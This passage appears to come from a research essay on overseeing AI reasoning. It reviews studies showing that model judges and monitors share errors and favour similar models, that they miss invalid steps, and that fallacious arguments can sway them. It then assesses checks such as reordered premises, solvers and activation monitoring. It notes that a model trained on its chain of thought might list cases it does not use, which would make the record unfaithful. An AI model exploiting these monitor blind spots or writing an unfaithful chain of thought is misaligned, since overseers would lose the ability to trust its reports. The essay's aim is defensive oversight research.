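Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The published measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

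Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. In a separate experiment, each of nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

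*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models again had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not the *r* in the formula.

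Neither study shows that models share logical fallacies. Goel and colleagues used questions from 14 subjects and 23 reasoning tasks but drew no separate conclusion about fallacies. Two models can choose the same wrong option because both lack the same fact or because that option looks plausible, without making the same invalid step in reasoning.

Mittal and Arike provide more direct evidence. They replaced one step in each of the 450 solutions with a plausible but invalid one, then asked the same three judges whether the new step followed from the steps before it.

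| Judge | Invalid steps caught | Valid steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

All three judges caught the same 79.8% of the invalid steps. If their failures were independent, that figure would be about 72%, so they tended to miss the same steps. The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 missed at least 23 of the 36 steps that o4-mini missed. If their failures were independent, it would have missed about 6 of them. Some of this overlap may come from replacement steps that were actually valid, since a language model wrote them.

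Mittal and Arike emphasize that the judges' misses also differ, and estimate that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. But an overseer who flagged every step that any judge objected to would also flag at least 29.6% of valid steps. A majority vote can instead reject correct answers that some models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

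The steps that o4-mini missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught. That is discouraging for oversight of reasoning with "or" and "if", because agents mostly do this reasoning in ordinary words.

A monitor also has to resist arguments that leave alternatives out. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models up to three fallacious arguments against answers the models had got right. One type was the false dilemma, which presents two options as if there were no others. Llama 3.1 405B avoided switching to the wrong answer 54% of the time on one set of questions and 89% on another. On the first set, GPT-4 avoided it 70% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 90%. These are older models, and the arguments could also include invented facts, which may have persuaded the models more than the fallacy did. The experiment doesn't show whether different models give in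 to the same arguments.

Checking a conclusion may be easier than drawing one, which is one reason for optimism about oversight. In the tests by Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, GPT-4 accepted the predicted fallacies less often than it produced them. However, using a person instead of a model as the monitor may not help much, since most people make these mistakes too.

### What an overseer can do

Four checks look promising, but researchers have tested none of them as a way for overseers to catch missed alternatives.

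| Check | Measured | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Generated problems with known fallacies | How often 38 models up to early 2025 made the predicted mistakes | The results predict mistakes in real work |
| Reversed premises | Some mistakes disappear, but without a reported rerun in the original order | A changed answer is a sign of a dropped case |
| Listed cases and a solver | A solver-based checker mostly agrees with human experts on which steps are valid | The translated problem keeps every case that the original left open |
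| Activation readings | Swapping an unwritten concept often changes the answer | A reading can reveal an alternative that the text omits |

Generated problems would be most useful if overseers gave the same ones to the model and its monitor and counted how often both fail on the same problem. The existing results give only separate totals for each model. Out of 383 problems, GPT-4.5 made an estimated 25 predicted fallacies and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 110. If Gemini monitored GPT-4.5, it might make the same error on anywhere from none to all of those 25 problems. If the two models' failures were independent, they would share about 7. The test would also need valid conclusions as controls.

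An overseer can test for this mistake by running a problem several times with its premises in each order, and sending it for review if the answers differ between orders. This requires neither a theory of fallacies nor an answer key. Matching answers are only weak reassurance, because most people make the mistake in either order. Real instructions are also harder to rearrange than puzzles, because the order of the steps can matter. Reversing "back up the files and delete the originals," for example, could destroy the files.

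A solver can supply the missing case. In the card game, an overseer would enter the premises along with the claim that Mary has *no* ace, and ask whether they could all be true together. The program would return the overlooked case, in which John has a queen. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate written proofs into logic and a solver check them. Their best version agreed with human experts on 95% of proofs, while language models that judged the proofs directly agreed on 71% to 84%, even when given a reference solution. A solver can also find bad reasoning behind a correct answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a proof in which GPT-3.5 reached the right conclusion through steps that were unsupported or contradicted the premises.

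A solver is less suitable for checking explanations of events. It would flag the inference from a foreign login to an intruder as unproven, but it would flag a correct diagnosis too, because evidence rarely rules out every other explanation. Even when it checks rules and instructions, a solver depends on a person or another system to state the problem correctly. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems.

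A model asked to list cases may leave some out. Wu and colleagues asked models for every way to prove a conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro found at least one valid proof for 96% of problems, but it found only 60% of the valid proofs overall, and 48% on problems with eight or more. Different proofs of one conclusion aren't the same as different possibilities, and the best models left out very few possibilities in Cohn and Blackwell's single-step questions. Still, an overseer can't assume that a long list is complete.

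It would also be risky to reward models in training for listing more cases in their chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on the chain of thought may make it a less faithful record of how models reach their decisions. A model might learn to list cases it doesn't use. Asking for the list in a separate question after the model has answered would affect the chain of thought less.

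The monitor may need more specific instructions too. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models averaged 60.9% on a check that a 20-line program could do perfectly, where guessing would have scored 50%. Adding a sentence that told the monitors what to compare raised accuracy to at least 99.7%. Without that sentence, more capable models did no better than less capable ones, although the sample was small. Telling a monitor to name another explanation that fits the evidence might therefore help more than using a stronger monitor, but nobody seems to have tested this on missed cases.

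Reading activations is the only one of the four checks that might distinguish a hidden alternative from one the model never had. If "travel" were active while the agent wrote about an intruder, the agent might have considered the trip. But the word might be active only because of Lisbon, and its absence wouldn't prove that the agent never considered the trip. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes activation monitoring as still at the research stage and notes that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. For now, this check is mainly available to model developers and to researchers working on open models.
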